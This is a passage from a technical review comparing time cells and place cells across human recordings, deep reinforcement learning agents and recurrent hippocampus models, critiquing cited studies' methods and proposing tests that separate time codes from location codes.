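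The remapping result also leaves open whether different neurons carry the two variables. Schonhaut and colleagues say they generally do, but in 43 neurons the response to a place depended on when the player visited it. These neurons resemble the "time-in-place" cells that O'Keefe and Krupic suspected. A team led by David Omer has since looked for such cells in bats, recording time cells while the animals hung in different parts of a room. According to the Hebrew University's brain research centre, ELSC (2023), one of the two kinds of time cell the team found fired in different sequences in different locations.

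### Neurons that change what they encode

A neuron can also stop encoding one variable and start encoding something else. Donoghue, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Single neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly shift representations*, looked for this in five epilepsy patients who did two very different tasks in a row. In the first, patients watched a series of pictures and pressed a key when one repeated. In the second, called Treasure Hunt, they walked to four treasure chests that appeared one at a time in random places on a virtual beach.

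The recordings covered 1,173 neurons, 565 in sessions with pictures of objects and 608 in sessions with faces. In the object sessions, 69 neurons responded to pictures in the first task. Of these, 17 (25%) fired differently in Treasure Hunt depending on whether the patient was heading for the first, second, third or fourth chest, compared with 14% of all neurons in the object sessions. Since the chests appeared in random places, a response to their order is closer to a time code than to a location code.

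The evidence for this switch is weak. The overlap in the object sessions had a p-value of 0.0044, but Donoghue and colleagues tested twelve overlaps, and correcting for this by multiplying the p-value by twelve raises it to just above 0.05. In the face sessions, the overlap was 18 of 102 neurons, about the number expected by chance. Donoghue and colleagues also treated neurons from different sessions as distinct, even when they came from the same patient, so some may be counted more than once.

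The possibility that a neuron encodes different variables in different tasks still matters for the remapping test. Donoghue and colleagues distinguish this from mixed selectivity, in which a neuron responds to several variables within one task. If a neuron encodes time in one task and pictures in another, the correlation between its time tuning in the two tasks will be near zero, just as it will be for a neuron whose preferred moment has moved. To tell whether the population still encodes time in the second task, the experimenter has to train a new decoder on data from that task. The presence of a location code can also depend on the task. In Treasure Hunt, there were no more place cells than expected by chance, but some neurons responded to the location of the chest the patient was heading for.

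### Running the test on an artificial network

Suppose that an agent does two tasks in the same two rooms, and that two of its units have these activations:

| | Unit 1, early | Unit 1, late | Unit 2, left room | Unit 2, right room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Task B | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Unit 1 ignores the room and unit 2 ignores the time. Write $t = +1$ for early and $-1$ for late, $x = +1$ for left and $-1$ for right, and $k = +1$ for task A and $-1$ for task B. Then

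$$r_1 = 2 + 2tk, \qquad r_2 = 2 + 2x.$$

Unit 1 has only an interaction between time and task, and unit 2 has only a main effect of location. A location decoder trained in task A works perfectly in task B, but a time decoder trained in task A is always wrong there. A new time decoder trained in task B is perfect, so the network still represents time, but differently. If unit 1 had stayed at 2 throughout task B, the new decoder would have failed too, which would have meant that these units no longer represented time.

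Replacing the two units with their sum and difference would mix both variables in each unit without changing any of these decoding results. A network can therefore pass the remapping test even if none of its units is specialised for time or location.

For a real network, the procedure would be as follows:

1. Choose two tasks that use the same places and the same range of episode lengths. Within each task, vary routes, speeds and starting points so that steps and locations don't match. Randomise the order of the tasks, which Goldmine couldn't do because the dig always came after the search.
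2. Keep the weights fixed while recording both tasks. If the network has to learn between them, return to the first task at the end. *Global remapping emerges as the mechanism for renewal of context-dependent behavior* used this check on a trained agent, whose activity in the first phase matched the last phase, in the same context, better than the middle one, so gradual drift couldn't explain the change.
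3. Use half of the episodes to choose units with time or location tuning in task A alone, which favours neither stable nor changed tuning. Fit the regression with the tasks coded as $+1$ and $-1$, so that a main effect is an average over both.
4. Use the other half to correlate each unit's tuning curves between tasks, and compare the result with the correlation between two sets of episodes from the same task.
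5. Train decoders for both time and location in each task and test them in the other. Where a decoder fails, train a new one to see whether the information is still there.
6. Test directly whether the time code changes more than the location code. Repeat the experiment on several networks trained from different random starting weights and treat each network as one observation, since thousands of units in one network are no more independent than neurons in one patient.
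7. Reverse the demands, so that the agent can use the same timing in both tasks but has to treat the places differently, and check whether the location code now changes while the time code stays the same.

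## Reinforcement learning agents with memory: time cells that mostly encode location

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring reward. Many such agents have a recurrent layer called a long short-term memory network (LSTM), whose learned gates control how much of its old activity each unit keeps at each step. Experimenters can give these agents the same kinds of task they give rats, record every unit, and remove any unit. Lin, Huang and Richards (2023) did all three in *Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents* and found many units that pass the usual tests for time cells. But when the agents could walk around, the units carried significant information only about location.

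### A clock made of eye movements

An earlier experiment shows how an agent with no memory can use location to track time. Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019), in *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, trained agents whose only action was to move their gaze on a simulated screen. Two flashes marked an interval of 10 to 100 frames (about 0.2 to 1.7 seconds), and the agent then had to wait equally long before looking at a target.

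The agents with an LSTM learned this almost perfectly and also handled intervals they had not been trained on. Deverett and colleagues summarised the activity of the 128 LSTM units by its first principal component, the direction along which it varied most. Activity in this direction rose between the flashes, then fell after the second flash, returning to its starting level once an equal interval had passed.

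Agents without a recurrent layer also learned the task, though more slowly and less accurately. Their networks process only the current frame, so they can't keep a count from one frame to the next. The agent's gaze followed a fixed path after the first flash, switched to another path at the second, and reached the target at about the right moment. The units in this network also tracked the interval, and a probe could presumably have read elapsed time from them. But without memory, that information could only come from the current frame, which depended on where the agent was looking. If an experimenter moved the gaze further along the path, the time read from the units would jump forward.

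### Fifty agents and three tasks

Lin and colleagues used agents with two outputs. The policy is the probability of choosing each action, and the value is an estimate of the reward still to come. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's contribution to the value by a discount of 0.99, so a reward of 1 that is 40 steps away contributes $0.99^{40} \approx 0.67$.

For each task, the team trained 50 agents from different random starting weights:

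- **Duration comparison.** The agent received two stimuli, each lasting between 10 and 40 steps, with a 20-step delay between them. It then had to indicate which had lasted longer.
- **Delayed non-match.** The agent received a "left" or "right" stimulus, waited 40 steps with no input, and then had to choose the one it hadn't received. This requires memory but no timing.
- **Non-match in an arena.** The agent did the non-match task in a small triangular arena, which it viewed from above. It had to walk to the stimuli, and it could move freely during the delay.

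The agents had 128 LSTM units in the first two tasks and 256 in the arena. After training, Lin and colleagues froze the weights, recorded 5,000 episodes, and calculated each unit's tuning curve for time.

They called a unit a ramping cell if a straight line fitted this curve closely, with a correlation of at least 0.9. For time cells, they used a measure of temporal information from neuroscience:

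$$I = \sum_t p(t)\,\lambda(t)\,\log_2\frac{\lambda(t)}{\bar\lambda}$$

Here $\lambda(t)$ is the unit's average activity at step $t$, $\bar\lambda$ is its overall average, and $p(t)$ is the share of the recording that falls at step $t$. A unit with a flat tuning curve scores zero. To qualify as a time cell, a unit had to score higher than at least 99 of its 100 shuffled versions. The shuffling used random circular shifts, as in the Goldmine analysis.

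If a unit was already labeled a ramping cell, they subtracted the fitted line first, so it received both labels only if its tuning curve had structure besides the ramp. Either label also required that the tuning curves from odd and even episodes agree.

### Untrained networks as a baseline

When Lin and colleagues applied the same criteria to untrained networks, almost every unit qualified as a time cell and none as a ramping cell.

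The time-cell test is easy to pass because any change in activity that repeats from episode to episode is enough, even without a bump at a particular moment. In an untrained LSTM the gates are typically about half open, so when a stimulus ends, the leftover activity roughly halves at every step. This decay gives a steep tuning curve. The shuffled curves are nearly flat because they average over decays that start at random moments. Artificial units also have no noise, so the odd and even episodes agree almost automatically.

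The number of time cells in a trained network is therefore weak evidence of what the network learned. The ramping cells are better evidence of learning, because they were absent before training and more common in the duration-comparison agents than in the non-match agents. But the number of ramping cells in the non-match task fell when the team stopped resetting the LSTM's activity to zero between trials.

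An untrained layer can be useful for keeping time. Deverett and colleagues froze an LSTM at its random starting weights and trained only the rest of the agent. The agent learned the interval task as well as one whose LSTM was trained. Random recurrent activity changes over time in a repeatable way, and the trained layers can learn to read elapsed time from it. So comparing a trained network with an untrained one shows only which codes training created, not which ones the agent uses.

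The baseline also depends on the type of network. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors*, trained agents to pick the longest of three stimuli. Their recurrent layer was a state space model, in which each unit holds a complex number. During a delay, the network multiplies it by a constant at every step:

$$h_i(t+1) = a_i\,h_i(t)$$

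If $a_i$ has size 1, the number rotates around a circle, and its real part rises and falls like a cosine. Suppose two units each make half a turn during a 40-step delay and differ only in where they start. The first starts at the top of the cosine, so its activity falls from 1 to −1, and it looks like a ramping cell. The second starts a quarter of a turn earlier, so its activity rises from 0 to 1 at step 20 and then returns to 0, and it looks like a time cell.

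Lu and colleagues classified 21.0% of the units as time cells and 61.8% as ramping cells. When they chose the starting values of $a_i$ by a method designed to compress past input efficiently, the units already formed a time-cell sequence before training, and training barely changed those values. When the starting values were random, no orderly sequence appeared even after training, yet the agents did the task about as well. This is good evidence that an agent can compare durations without an orderly sequence of time cells.

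### Ramps in the value pathway

The non-match agents had no need to keep time, so it is odd that they developed ramping cells. Lin and colleagues suspected that the value estimate was responsible. If an agent will earn a reward of 1 at the end of a 40-step delay, the correct value rises from 0.67 to 1 as the reward gets closer, and this is already a ramp. (The formula for discounted reward in the paper adds up past rewards instead of future ones. This is presumably a slip, since the text describes value as an estimate of future reward.)

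To test this, the team built agents with two separate recurrent networks, one for value and one for policy. Many of these agents failed to learn the non-match task. In those that learned it, the value pathway contained single-peaked time cells and ramping cells. The policy pathway had oscillating activity during the delay and almost no ramping cells. Some policy units still passed the time-cell test, but their tuning curves looked very different.

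The two pathways also responded differently to the stimulus. Value units had nearly identical tuning curves after left and right stimuli, with correlations close to 1, while the correlations for most policy units were negative. This makes sense because both stimuli lead to the same reward but require opposite choices.

In these agents, the value pathway doesn't affect behaviour after training, because value estimates are used only for learning. The units that look most like the time cells of neuroscience are in this pathway, so they don't control what the trained agent does. In the standard agents, policy and value share one recurrent layer, so the same units could serve both.

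A value ramp also encodes progress towards reward, which is the simpler explanation for many of the cells in the treadmill experiments. One could separate progress coding from a time code in an agent by keeping the delay the same and changing when the reward arrives.

### Randomising one variable at a time

In the arena, Lin and colleagues again found units with reliable time tuning. But if an agent keeps to similar routes, this might really be location tuning, as in the corridor. To check, they extended the information measure to three variables, stimulus $s$, time $t$ and location $l$:

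$$I = \sum_{s,t,l} p(s,t,l)\,\lambda(s,t,l)\,\log_2\frac{\lambda(s,t,l)}{\bar\lambda}$$

The test then works as follows:

1. For each unit, find the average activity for every combination of stimulus, time and location, and calculate $I$.
2. Replace the time label on every observation with a random one, drawn from the same distribution of times. Leave the stimulus and location labels alone.
3. Calculate $I$ again. If it falls, the time labels supplied information that stimulus and location could not.
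4. Do the same for stimulus and for location, and compare the results across all units.

For a small example, leave out the stimulus and suppose that an agent spends equal amounts of time in four situations. One unit has these average activities:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 1.0 | 0 |
| Late | 0.8 | 0 |

The overall average is 0.45, and the formula gives $I = 0.454$. Randomising the time labels makes the unit's average on the left 0.9 for every time label and lowers $I$ only slightly, to 0.450. Randomising the location labels changes the averages to 0.5 for early and 0.4 for late, and $I$ drops to 0.004. The test therefore correctly identifies the unit as mainly a location unit.

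In the two tasks without movement, randomising either time or stimulus significantly reduced the information (p < 0.00001 for each). In the arena, only randomising location did:

| Variable randomised | Memory needed | Memory not needed |
|---|---|---|
| Location | p = 0.00001 | p = 0.00001 |
| Time | p = 0.117 | p = 0.468 |
| Stimulus | p = 0.144 | p = 0.330 |

In the right-hand column, the correct choice was always "left", so the agent could forget the stimulus.

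The location result is strong evidence that these units carry spatial information beyond what time and stimulus can explain. A researcher who had plotted activity only against time would have called many of them time cells. However, the results for time don't rule out a time code in the network.

The measure hardly responds to modest changes in activity. The unit in the example is 20% less active late than early, but randomising time reduces its information by only 1%. Yet if the unit has no noise, a decoder can tell early from late perfectly whenever the agent is on the left. The formula measures how unevenly a unit's average activity is spread over the situations, not how well another part of the network could read the time from it.

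Another problem is that the agent chose its own route. Take a pure time unit, with activity 1 early and 0 late, and suppose that the agent tends to be on the left early and on the right late. The more reliable this habit is, the less the unit loses when time is randomised:

| How often location matches time | Original $I$ | Time randomised | Location randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
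| 80% | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The last row describes the corridor, where randomising one variable makes no difference because the other supplies the same information. The arena was probably somewhere in between, because every delay began with the agent at the stimulus it had just visited, and a small penalty for nearly every action discouraged wandering before and after the delay.

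The statistics also leave room for doubt. Lin and colleagues describe the Kruskal–Wallis test as a paired test, but it compares separate groups. If ten units with very different amounts of information each lose 5%, the values before and after overlap almost completely, and the test will miss the loss. The team also corrected the p-values for multiple comparisons. All four non-significant values are exact multiples of 0.003, which suggests that the correction multiplied them by three. If so, the uncorrected values for time and stimulus in the memory task would be 0.039 and 0.048, just under the usual threshold. On the other hand, the test treated units from the same agent as independent, which tends to make p-values too small.

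The stimulus result is the clearest sign that the test can miss information contained in the network's activity. In the memory version, the agent had to remember the stimulus to choose correctly, and it learned to do so. Lin and colleagues also report that the recurrent activity differed between the two stimuli. Yet randomising the stimulus had no significant effect. The test could miss information about time in the same way.

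A more direct test would train a decoder to read the time while the agent stays on one square for the whole delay, or only from moments when it stands on the same square. If the decoder failed, that would be much better evidence that the time tuning came from location.

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) suggests why time cells and place cells are easy to confuse. Its linear decoders could use an agent's current recurrent activity to recover the agent's position up to 50–100 steps into the past and future. A unit that peaks at step 30 might therefore encode the place the agent usually reaches a little later, rather than elapsed time.

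Lin, Yiu and Leibold (2025), in *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator*, built an agent with a recurrent circuit that stores a memory of the recent past by passing brief inputs along a sequence of units. After the agent learned a maze, units in the network had place fields, which changed with the task. A circuit designed to track when events happened can help produce a code for the agent's location.

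### Lesioning and silencing

Lin and colleagues disabled units in two ways to test whether the agents without movement used their time cells and ramping cells. In a lesion, they set a unit's activity to zero at every step while the agent did the task. This changed the input to the other units, so their later activity changed too. In silencing, they let the recurrent layer run normally and set the chosen units to zero only in a copy of its activity, which they passed at each step to the layers that compute the policy.

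The difference is easy to see in a network with two units. Unit $a$ always has activity 1, and unit $c$ adds it up:

$$c(t+1) = c(t) + a(t)$$

The policy reads only $c$. Lesioning $a$ stops the count, so the agent can no longer keep time. Silencing $a$ has no effect, because $a$ is removed from the copy after $c$ has already received its input. A lesion therefore shows that something in the network depends on $a$, while silencing shows that the policy doesn't read $a$ directly.

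Lin and colleagues removed units in steps of 5, up to 125 of the 128, and repeated each removal with 50 random selections per agent. In both tasks, removing time cells, ramping cells or randomly chosen units reduced performance by about the same amount. It took many more silenced units than lesioned units to affect performance. They concluded that the units contribute largely by sustaining the recurrent activity, and that the policy reads from many units at once.

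Overlap between the groups weakens the comparison between types of unit. If most units count as time cells, a random selection will consist mostly of time cells. When the team ran out of ramping cells to remove, they filled the rest of the group with other units. Any two groups of 100 units out of 128 must share at least 72, so differences between the types could only show up clearly when the groups were small. The comparison between lesioning and silencing doesn't have this problem, because it is between two ways of removing the same type of unit.

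The experiment also measured only whether the agent made the right final choice. Separating a time code from a position code causally would require testing both timing and navigation. The arena agent would be a good candidate for this if its task also required it to judge a duration.

### Decoding time when the agent is wrong

In the duration-comparison task, Lin and colleagues trained a linear decoder to read elapsed time from correct trials. The decoder was equally accurate on trials in which the agent chose wrongly. An earlier study of rats found a similar separation between the time code in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, and the animals' judgements of duration. *Time cell encoding is decoupled from time perception* (Huang, Lin and Richards, 2022) had already reported comparable accuracy on correct and wrong trials in agents with 512 units. Its decoder read elapsed time during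 the stimulus with 99.56% accuracy.

In an artificial network, however, this result is almost inevitable. Lin and colleagues reset the LSTM to zero between trials, froze the weights and gave the agent the same input at every step of a stimulus. For any given pair of durations, the recurrent activity up to the choice should be identical on every trial. The agent then samples its answer from the policy's probabilities, so the same activity can lead to a correct choice on one trial and a wrong one on another. A decoder could do worse on wrong trials only because they include a different mix of durations. The same comparison is informative in rats because their neurons are noisy, so activity can differ between trials with the same durations.

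Even with noise, accurate decoding on wrong trials wouldn't show that the agent ignores its time code. Suppose the first stimulus lasts 25 steps and the second lasts 30. An agent could time both correctly and still choose wrongly because it has forgotten the first duration by the time the second ends. Detecting this would require decoding the remembered first duration while the second stimulus is running, and checking whether the decoded value is less accurate before wrong choices than before correct ones.

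The set-up also largely explains why the units tracked absolute time. Both Huang and colleagues and Lin and colleagues found that most units kept the same tuning curve whether the stimulus was short or long. A unit that peaked at step 12 of a 40-step stimulus also peaked at step 12 of a 20-step stimulus. By contrast, many of the rat cells that O'Keefe and Krupic describe fired proportionally later when the wait got longer.

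But at step 12 the agent had no information about how long the stimulus would last, so its activity during the first stimulus had to be the same in both cases. No unit could have stretched its tuning to match the stimulus's duration. The finding does rule out a code for the fraction of the stimulus completed, but only because the task made such a code impossible. A fair comparison with the rats would require signaling the duration at the start or keeping it the same for a long block of trials.

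Designers can also build proportional timing into an agent. Kabir, Mochizuki-Freeman and Tiganj (2024) did this in *Deep reinforcement learning with time-scale invariant memory* because animals learn about as efficiently when all the intervals in a task are stretched by the same factor.

### Timing in newer agents

Since 2025, a group at Ghent University has studied several agents that keep time without a visible clock. In *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent*, Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to watch a video and press a button on every fourth frame. Most of its LSTM units oscillated with a period of four frames, and the units with the most weight in the decision to press had the largest oscillations.

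The trained agent got the maximum reward of 5 on a blank video and 4.35 on a video of random frames, so it wasn't relying on visual cues. Agents trained only on blank or random frames never learned the task, so the cues were still necessary during training.

Lin and colleagues also found oscillations in their policy pathway, and Pednekar and colleagues analysed only the network that chooses actions, so the two results are consistent. But an agent that has to press every four frames needs some activity that repeats every four frames, so the oscillation may reflect the rhythm of the response more than a general way of keeping time. The oscillation also gives only the number of frames since the last press. A unit with a period of four has the same activity at frames 3, 7 and 11, so its activity can't be used to distinguish them.

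*Modulation of temporal decision-making in a deep reinforcement learning agent* (Pednekar, Khaluf and colleagues, 2025) used a less rhythmic task, a cooking game in which agents put an onion in an oven and collected the soup after 7 to 10 steps, with no signal that it was ready. Agents that also had to compare numbers during the wait started checking the oven significantly later than agents that didn't, as people tend to do when a second task distracts them. But a preliminary analysis of the LSTM found no clear evidence of a dedicated timer. The training method encouraged the agents to move around while the soup cooked, so they may have kept time partly through their movements.

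*Chronocooked* (Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues, 2026) uses a later version of the game to try to detect whether an agent keeps time with an embodied strategy, repeating a fixed series of movements that takes the right amount of time, or an implicit one, keeping time internally. The researchers count how many different series of movements an agent uses when it starts from different squares. A count close to one suggests an embodied strategy, and a high count suggests an implicit one.

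Recurrent agents with 125 or 256 units used many different series of actions, and they started checking the oven later when the soup took longer. Agents without a recurrent layer mostly checked the oven continually from the start, which earns the reward without any timing.

In another task, the agent had to deliver the soup to one counter after a short cooking time and to a different counter after a long one. Agents without a recurrent layer succeeded in only 8.3% of the runs in which they learned to deliver soup at all, compared with 100% for an LSTM with 125 units. When the soup was ready, the agent's input contained the layout, the state of the oven, what the agent was carrying and its location. Only the location could depend on the cooking time, so the successful agents without a recurrent layer must have used it to tell how long the soup had cooked, much as Deverett's agents used their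 gaze.

Counting series of movements isn't a conclusive test for the recurrent agents. An agent that starts from eight squares might need eight different routes to reach the oven at the right moment, and would then score as implicit even if it relied entirely on its movements. Moving the agent to another square halfway through the wait would be a better test. If it keeps time internally, it should still collect the soup at the right moment, allowing for the walk back. If it tells time by its location, it should be early or late by an amount that depends on where it was put.

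Agents built on language models have a different problem, because their steps don't take a fixed amount of time. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) points out that a language model receives tokens and has no direct access to elapsed time. The study asked models which of two tasks would take them longer, using pairs in which the task that looked more complex was not necessarily the slower one. The models did no better than chance, and sometimes worse. Clock readings may not be enough to fix this. In a test described in *AgentTime* (2026), agents kept failing to notice that their information was out of date, even when they had timestamps. Encoding sequence index perfectly would not help much either, since an agent can produce its next 500 tokens in a few seconds or stop partway through them to wait an hour for a program to finish.

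## Recurrent models of the hippocampus: one network, two codes, several environments

Lin and colleagues trained their agents with reward, but other recurrent networks learn by filling in missing parts of their input. Researchers use these networks to model CA3, a heavily interconnected part of the hippocampus that is thought to help an animal recall a whole memory from a fragment. In *When and Where*, Yu, Wang and Balasubramanian (2026) found that one such network design develops units resembling time cells when its input depends on time, and units resembling place cells when its input depends on location. They conclude that the two kinds of cell share an origin. If so, it is less clear what separating them would mean.

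### A network that fills in missing input

The network has 512 recurrent units and receives 100 sensory channels, with some or all of the input hidden. Its units follow the equation

$$\tau\frac{dv}{dt} = -v + W_{rc}\,r + W_{in}\,e + b + \eta$$

where $v$ is the list of the units' internal states, $e$ is the sensory input, $b$ is a constant offset and $\eta$ is noise. The activity $r$ is $v$ with negative values set to zero, plus a little more noise. $W_{in}$ carries the input to the units and $W_{rc}$ connects the units to each other. The term $-v$ makes each unit forget, with a time constant $\tau$ of 10 seconds. A third set of weights turns $r$ into $\hat{e}$, the network's reconstruction of the complete input.

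Training minimises

$$L = \frac{1}{DTB}\sum_{d,t,b}(\hat{e}_{dtb} - e_{dtb})^2 + \frac{0.0001}{N}\sum_{n}\bar{r}_n^{\,2}$$

The first term is the average reconstruction error over $D$ channels, $T$ time steps and $B$ training sequences. The second is a small penalty on the average activity $\bar{r}_n$ of each of the $N$ units. Neither term has time or location as a target, so any code for them has to come from the structure of the input.

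To look for time cells, Yu and colleagues sorted the units by when their average activity peaked. They then correlated each unit's peak time with the width of its field, which is how long its activity stayed above half of its range. A positive correlation counts as a sign of time cells because, in animals, time cells that fire later also fire for longer.

For place cells, they used spatial information content:

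$$\text{SIC} = \sum_m p_m\,\frac{r_m}{\bar{r}}\,\log_2\frac{r_m}{\bar{r}}$$

Here $p_m$ is the share of time the agent spends in section $m$ of the track, $r_m$ is the unit's average activity there, and $\bar{r}$ is its overall average. This is Lin and colleagues' measure, divided by the unit's average activity and applied to location alone.

Both measures have problems. Yu and colleagues divided their circular track into 18 sections and called a unit a place cell if its SIC was above 8. But if the agent visits the sections equally often, the highest possible SIC is $\log_2 18 \approx 4.2$, for a unit that is active in only one section. The sections were probably smaller than stated, or the visits were very uneven. Either way, the number of place cells in any one condition is hard to interpret, although comparisons between conditions may still be useful.

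Field broadening isn't specific to time. Alipour, James and colleagues point out in *Self-supervised learning of scale-invariant neural representations of space and time* that place fields also get wider with distance from a boundary when an animal has to rely on its own movements instead of visual cues. A network's estimate of time or position gets worse the longer the network goes without new information, so broad fields may only show that the last useful input was long ago.

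### Waiting, running and running blind

In the time task, the simulated agent stays still for 20 seconds while two half-second events occur, at about 2.5 and 17.5 seconds. The network receives partly hidden input for the first 3 seconds and nothing after that, and must produce the second event at the right moment. After training, units peaked one after another between the events, and those that peaked later tended to have wider fields (correlation 0.89). Fields became narrower again in the units that peaked closest to the second event, as in some recordings from rats.

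These units can't be tracking location, because the location never changes. But the gap between the events is always 15 seconds, so they could be tracking progress through the gap rather than elapsed time. Telling the two apart would require training the network on gaps of different lengths, with a cue at the start of each gap indicating its length.

Yu and colleagues don't report results for an untrained network. Decay alone could make elapsed time readable from the network's activity, as in Lin and colleagues' untrained agents, since a unit that receives no input still has about 22% of its activity after 15 seconds. The orderly sequence of peaks is therefore better evidence of learning than the readability of elapsed time.

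In the space task, each sensory channel varies smoothly from place to place. Units developed place fields in a square room and on the circular track. On the track, the units sorted by peak time also formed a sequence, but without systematic broadening.

The "spacetime" task combines the two. The agent runs two laps of the track in 10 seconds. The network receives the sensory input from lap one only and must predict the input of lap two. Some units were active in lap one and had narrow fields. Others were active in lap two and had fields that widened as the lap went on. These units were also less selective for location, though they still had some spatial tuning. Yu and colleagues interpret them as "predictive place cells" that encode location and elapsed time together.

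The design of the task makes this interpretation doubtful. The network has no velocity input, so once the sensory input stops, it receives no information about how the agent is moving. Its activity in lap two can depend only on what happened in lap one, the time since then and noise. If the agent stopped halfway round, the activity would continue as if the agent were still moving. The units are tuned to the agent's actual location in lap two only because elapsed time predicts that location, which is the same confound as in the corridor.

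The units might still represent a predicted location, since the input from lap one contains information about the agent's speed. The treadmill test could settle this if the speed varied between runs but stayed constant within each run. A unit that tracks predicted location would then peak later on slow runs, and a unit that tracks time wouldn't.

The speeds in the published experiment are unclear. At the stated average of 2 cm/s, the agent would cover 20 cm in 10 seconds, less than a third of a lap even along the inner edge.

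### Blending the inputs

Yu and colleagues also changed the input gradually from spatial to temporal. The agent ran two laps with a timed event in each, and successive versions of the task made fewer of the 100 channels depend on location and more depend on the events. The number of place cells dropped quickly, then stayed around 50 even when temporal channels clearly outnumbered spatial ones, and approached zero only when nearly all the channels were temporal. The broadening typical of time cells became prominent only near that point.

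One experiment lengthened the events in the time task, and a related one shortened the periods with spatial input in the spacetime task. In both, the activity came to resemble that in the other task. As the periods with spatial input got shorter, for example, the number of place cells fell and more time cells bridged the gap.

The paper describes units that "transition smoothly" between the two kinds of cell, but its evidence is about populations: counts of place cells, correlations across units, and activity plots re-sorted for each condition. None of these tracks a particular unit from one blend to the next, so the same results could occur if some units became inactive while others became active. The treadmill experiments on rats had the same limitation.

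As Yu and colleagues suggest, spatial input may also have a lasting influence simply because there is more of it. Spatial channels are active all along the track, whereas temporal channels are almost silent except during the two events, so fifty spatial channels provide much more input than fifty temporal ones. One could test this with temporal channels that vary throughout the trial, in the same way every time. If place cells still dominated, that would be much better evidence that the network favours location.

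### What the recurrent weights explain

To explain the sequences, Yu and colleagues built a recurrent weight matrix by hand. They arranged the units in their intended firing order and made each one excite nearby later units (weight 0.2) and inhibit nearby earlier ones (−0.1). Activity then moves forward along the line and can't easily move back. When they replaced the recurrent weights of the network trained on the time task with this matrix, the network still produced a broadening sequence. It did so even with random input and output weights, although the fields were wider and the reconstruction was worse.

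This shows that such weights are sufficient for a sequence, but it doesn't show that the trained network uses them. When sorted by peak time, the trained matrix had a similar overall asymmetry to the handmade one but didn't match it exactly. The paper therefore compares summary statistics, such as the matrices' eigenvalues, which describe how fast patterns of activity grow or shrink. By these measures, the handmade matrix is more similar to the time-task matrix than to the space-task matrix. However, most of the time-task matrix's eigenvalues look like those of a random matrix and may be left over from the random starting weights. Comparing the matrix before and after training would show whether they are.

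The broader theory is that time and place codes both come from filling gaps in experience. The complete sensory input traces a path through a space with one dimension per channel, and hiding part of the input leaves a gap in the path. The network has to fill the gap with its own activity, which drifts further from the true path as the gap gets longer and returns quickly when input resumes. This activity looks like time cells if the missing input depends only on when things happen, and like place cells or a mixture of the two if it also depends on location.

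This is a plausible account of why one design can learn either code. But the weight analysis compares two separately trained matrices, one for time and one for space, so it provides little evidence about how a single trained network would keep the two codes separate.

### Turning time into location with a velocity signal

Alipour and colleagues give a more exact account of how one mechanism can produce both codes. Their network begins with 100 units that decay at different rates $s$ after an event:

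$$\frac{dF}{dt} = v(t)\,\bigl(-sF + f(t)\bigr)$$

Here $f(t)$ is a brief pulse that sets $F$ to 1, and $v(t)$ controls how fast everything runs. If $v$ is always 1, then $F = e^{-st}$ and the unit decays with time. If $v$ is the animal's velocity, $dx/dt$, the time steps cancel:

$$\frac{dF}{dx} = -sF, \qquad F = e^{-sx}$$

The unit's activity now decays with distance from the starting point, regardless of the animal's speed. It stays constant if the animal stops and rises again if the animal turns back.

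The next layer turns these decays into bumps by adding and subtracting them. For example, $e^{-0.1u} - e^{-0.2u}$ starts at zero, peaks at $u \approx 6.9$ and falls again. Halving both rates moves the peak to about 13.9 and makes the bump twice as wide. The bump is a time cell if $u$ is time and a place cell if $u$ is location. In both cases its width grows in proportion to the position of its peak, which is another reason not to treat broadening as a distinguishing feature of time cells.

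Earlier models set the weights of this layer by hand. Alipour and colleagues trained them on a simulated 180 cm track by making the network reconstruct the decaying units' activity. Reliable scaling appeared when the units in the bump layer all used the same 19 weights and each received input only from nearby decaying units. The correlation between peak and width was then at least 0.95, and the same weights also produced place cells on a 300 cm track. In some settings, though, the reported averages and standard errors imply that only one of three training runs produced any place cells.

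The experiment evaluated only place cells. In the model, time cells are the special case in which velocity is fixed at 1. The claim about time cells therefore follows from the equation, and the experiment adds no separate evidence that a network uses both codes at once.

No place cells appeared in any setting when velocity was an ordinary input that the units added up, instead of a signal controlling their decay. Alipour and colleagues suggest that the control of decay might be critical. It can't be critical for recurrent networks in general, because Pettersen, Schøyen and colleagues, in *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map*, obtained place-like units from a recurrent network with velocity as an ordinary input. That network's recurrent weights were trainable, whereas the decaying units in the autoencoder have fixed dynamics.

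### What "dissociable" means when one mechanism gives both codes

A small change to the equation for the decaying units shows why a shared mechanism doesn't settle whether two codes are separate. Let $g$ be a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly velocity controls the decay, and measure speed as a multiple of some standard speed. After the starting event,

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = -s\,\bigl[\,g\,v + (1-g)\,\bigr]F, \qquad F = e^{-s\,[\,g x + (1-g)t\,]}$$

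The unit tracks time when $g = 0$ and location when $g = 1$. At intermediate values it tracks a mixture of the two, like the treadmill cells that followed both time and distance.

If every unit has the same $g$, the activity of the whole population depends only on $gx + (1-g)t$. With $g = 0.5$, the activity is identical at location 4 after 8 seconds and at location 8 after 4 seconds, so no decoder can recover both position and time, and the codes fail even the decoding test. Changing $g$ between tasks would turn time cells into place cells, although the network would never represent time and position separately.

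But if half of the units have $g = 0$ and half have $g = 1$, a decoder can read both variables, different units carry them, and removing one half leaves the other intact. The equation and the way the bumps form have not changed. Two codes with a shared origin may or may not be dissociable, depending on how the trained network arranges them.

The difference between a time code and a location code is easiest to see when the agent stands still, because the time code has to keep changing while the location code has to stay the same. A related problem arises between two kinds of location code. In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026) connected a network that produces place cells to one that receives motion input, but did not get grid cells. They suggest that place cells benefit from slow changes in activity, whereas grid cells need activity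 that holds steady when the agent is still and changes quickly when it moves.

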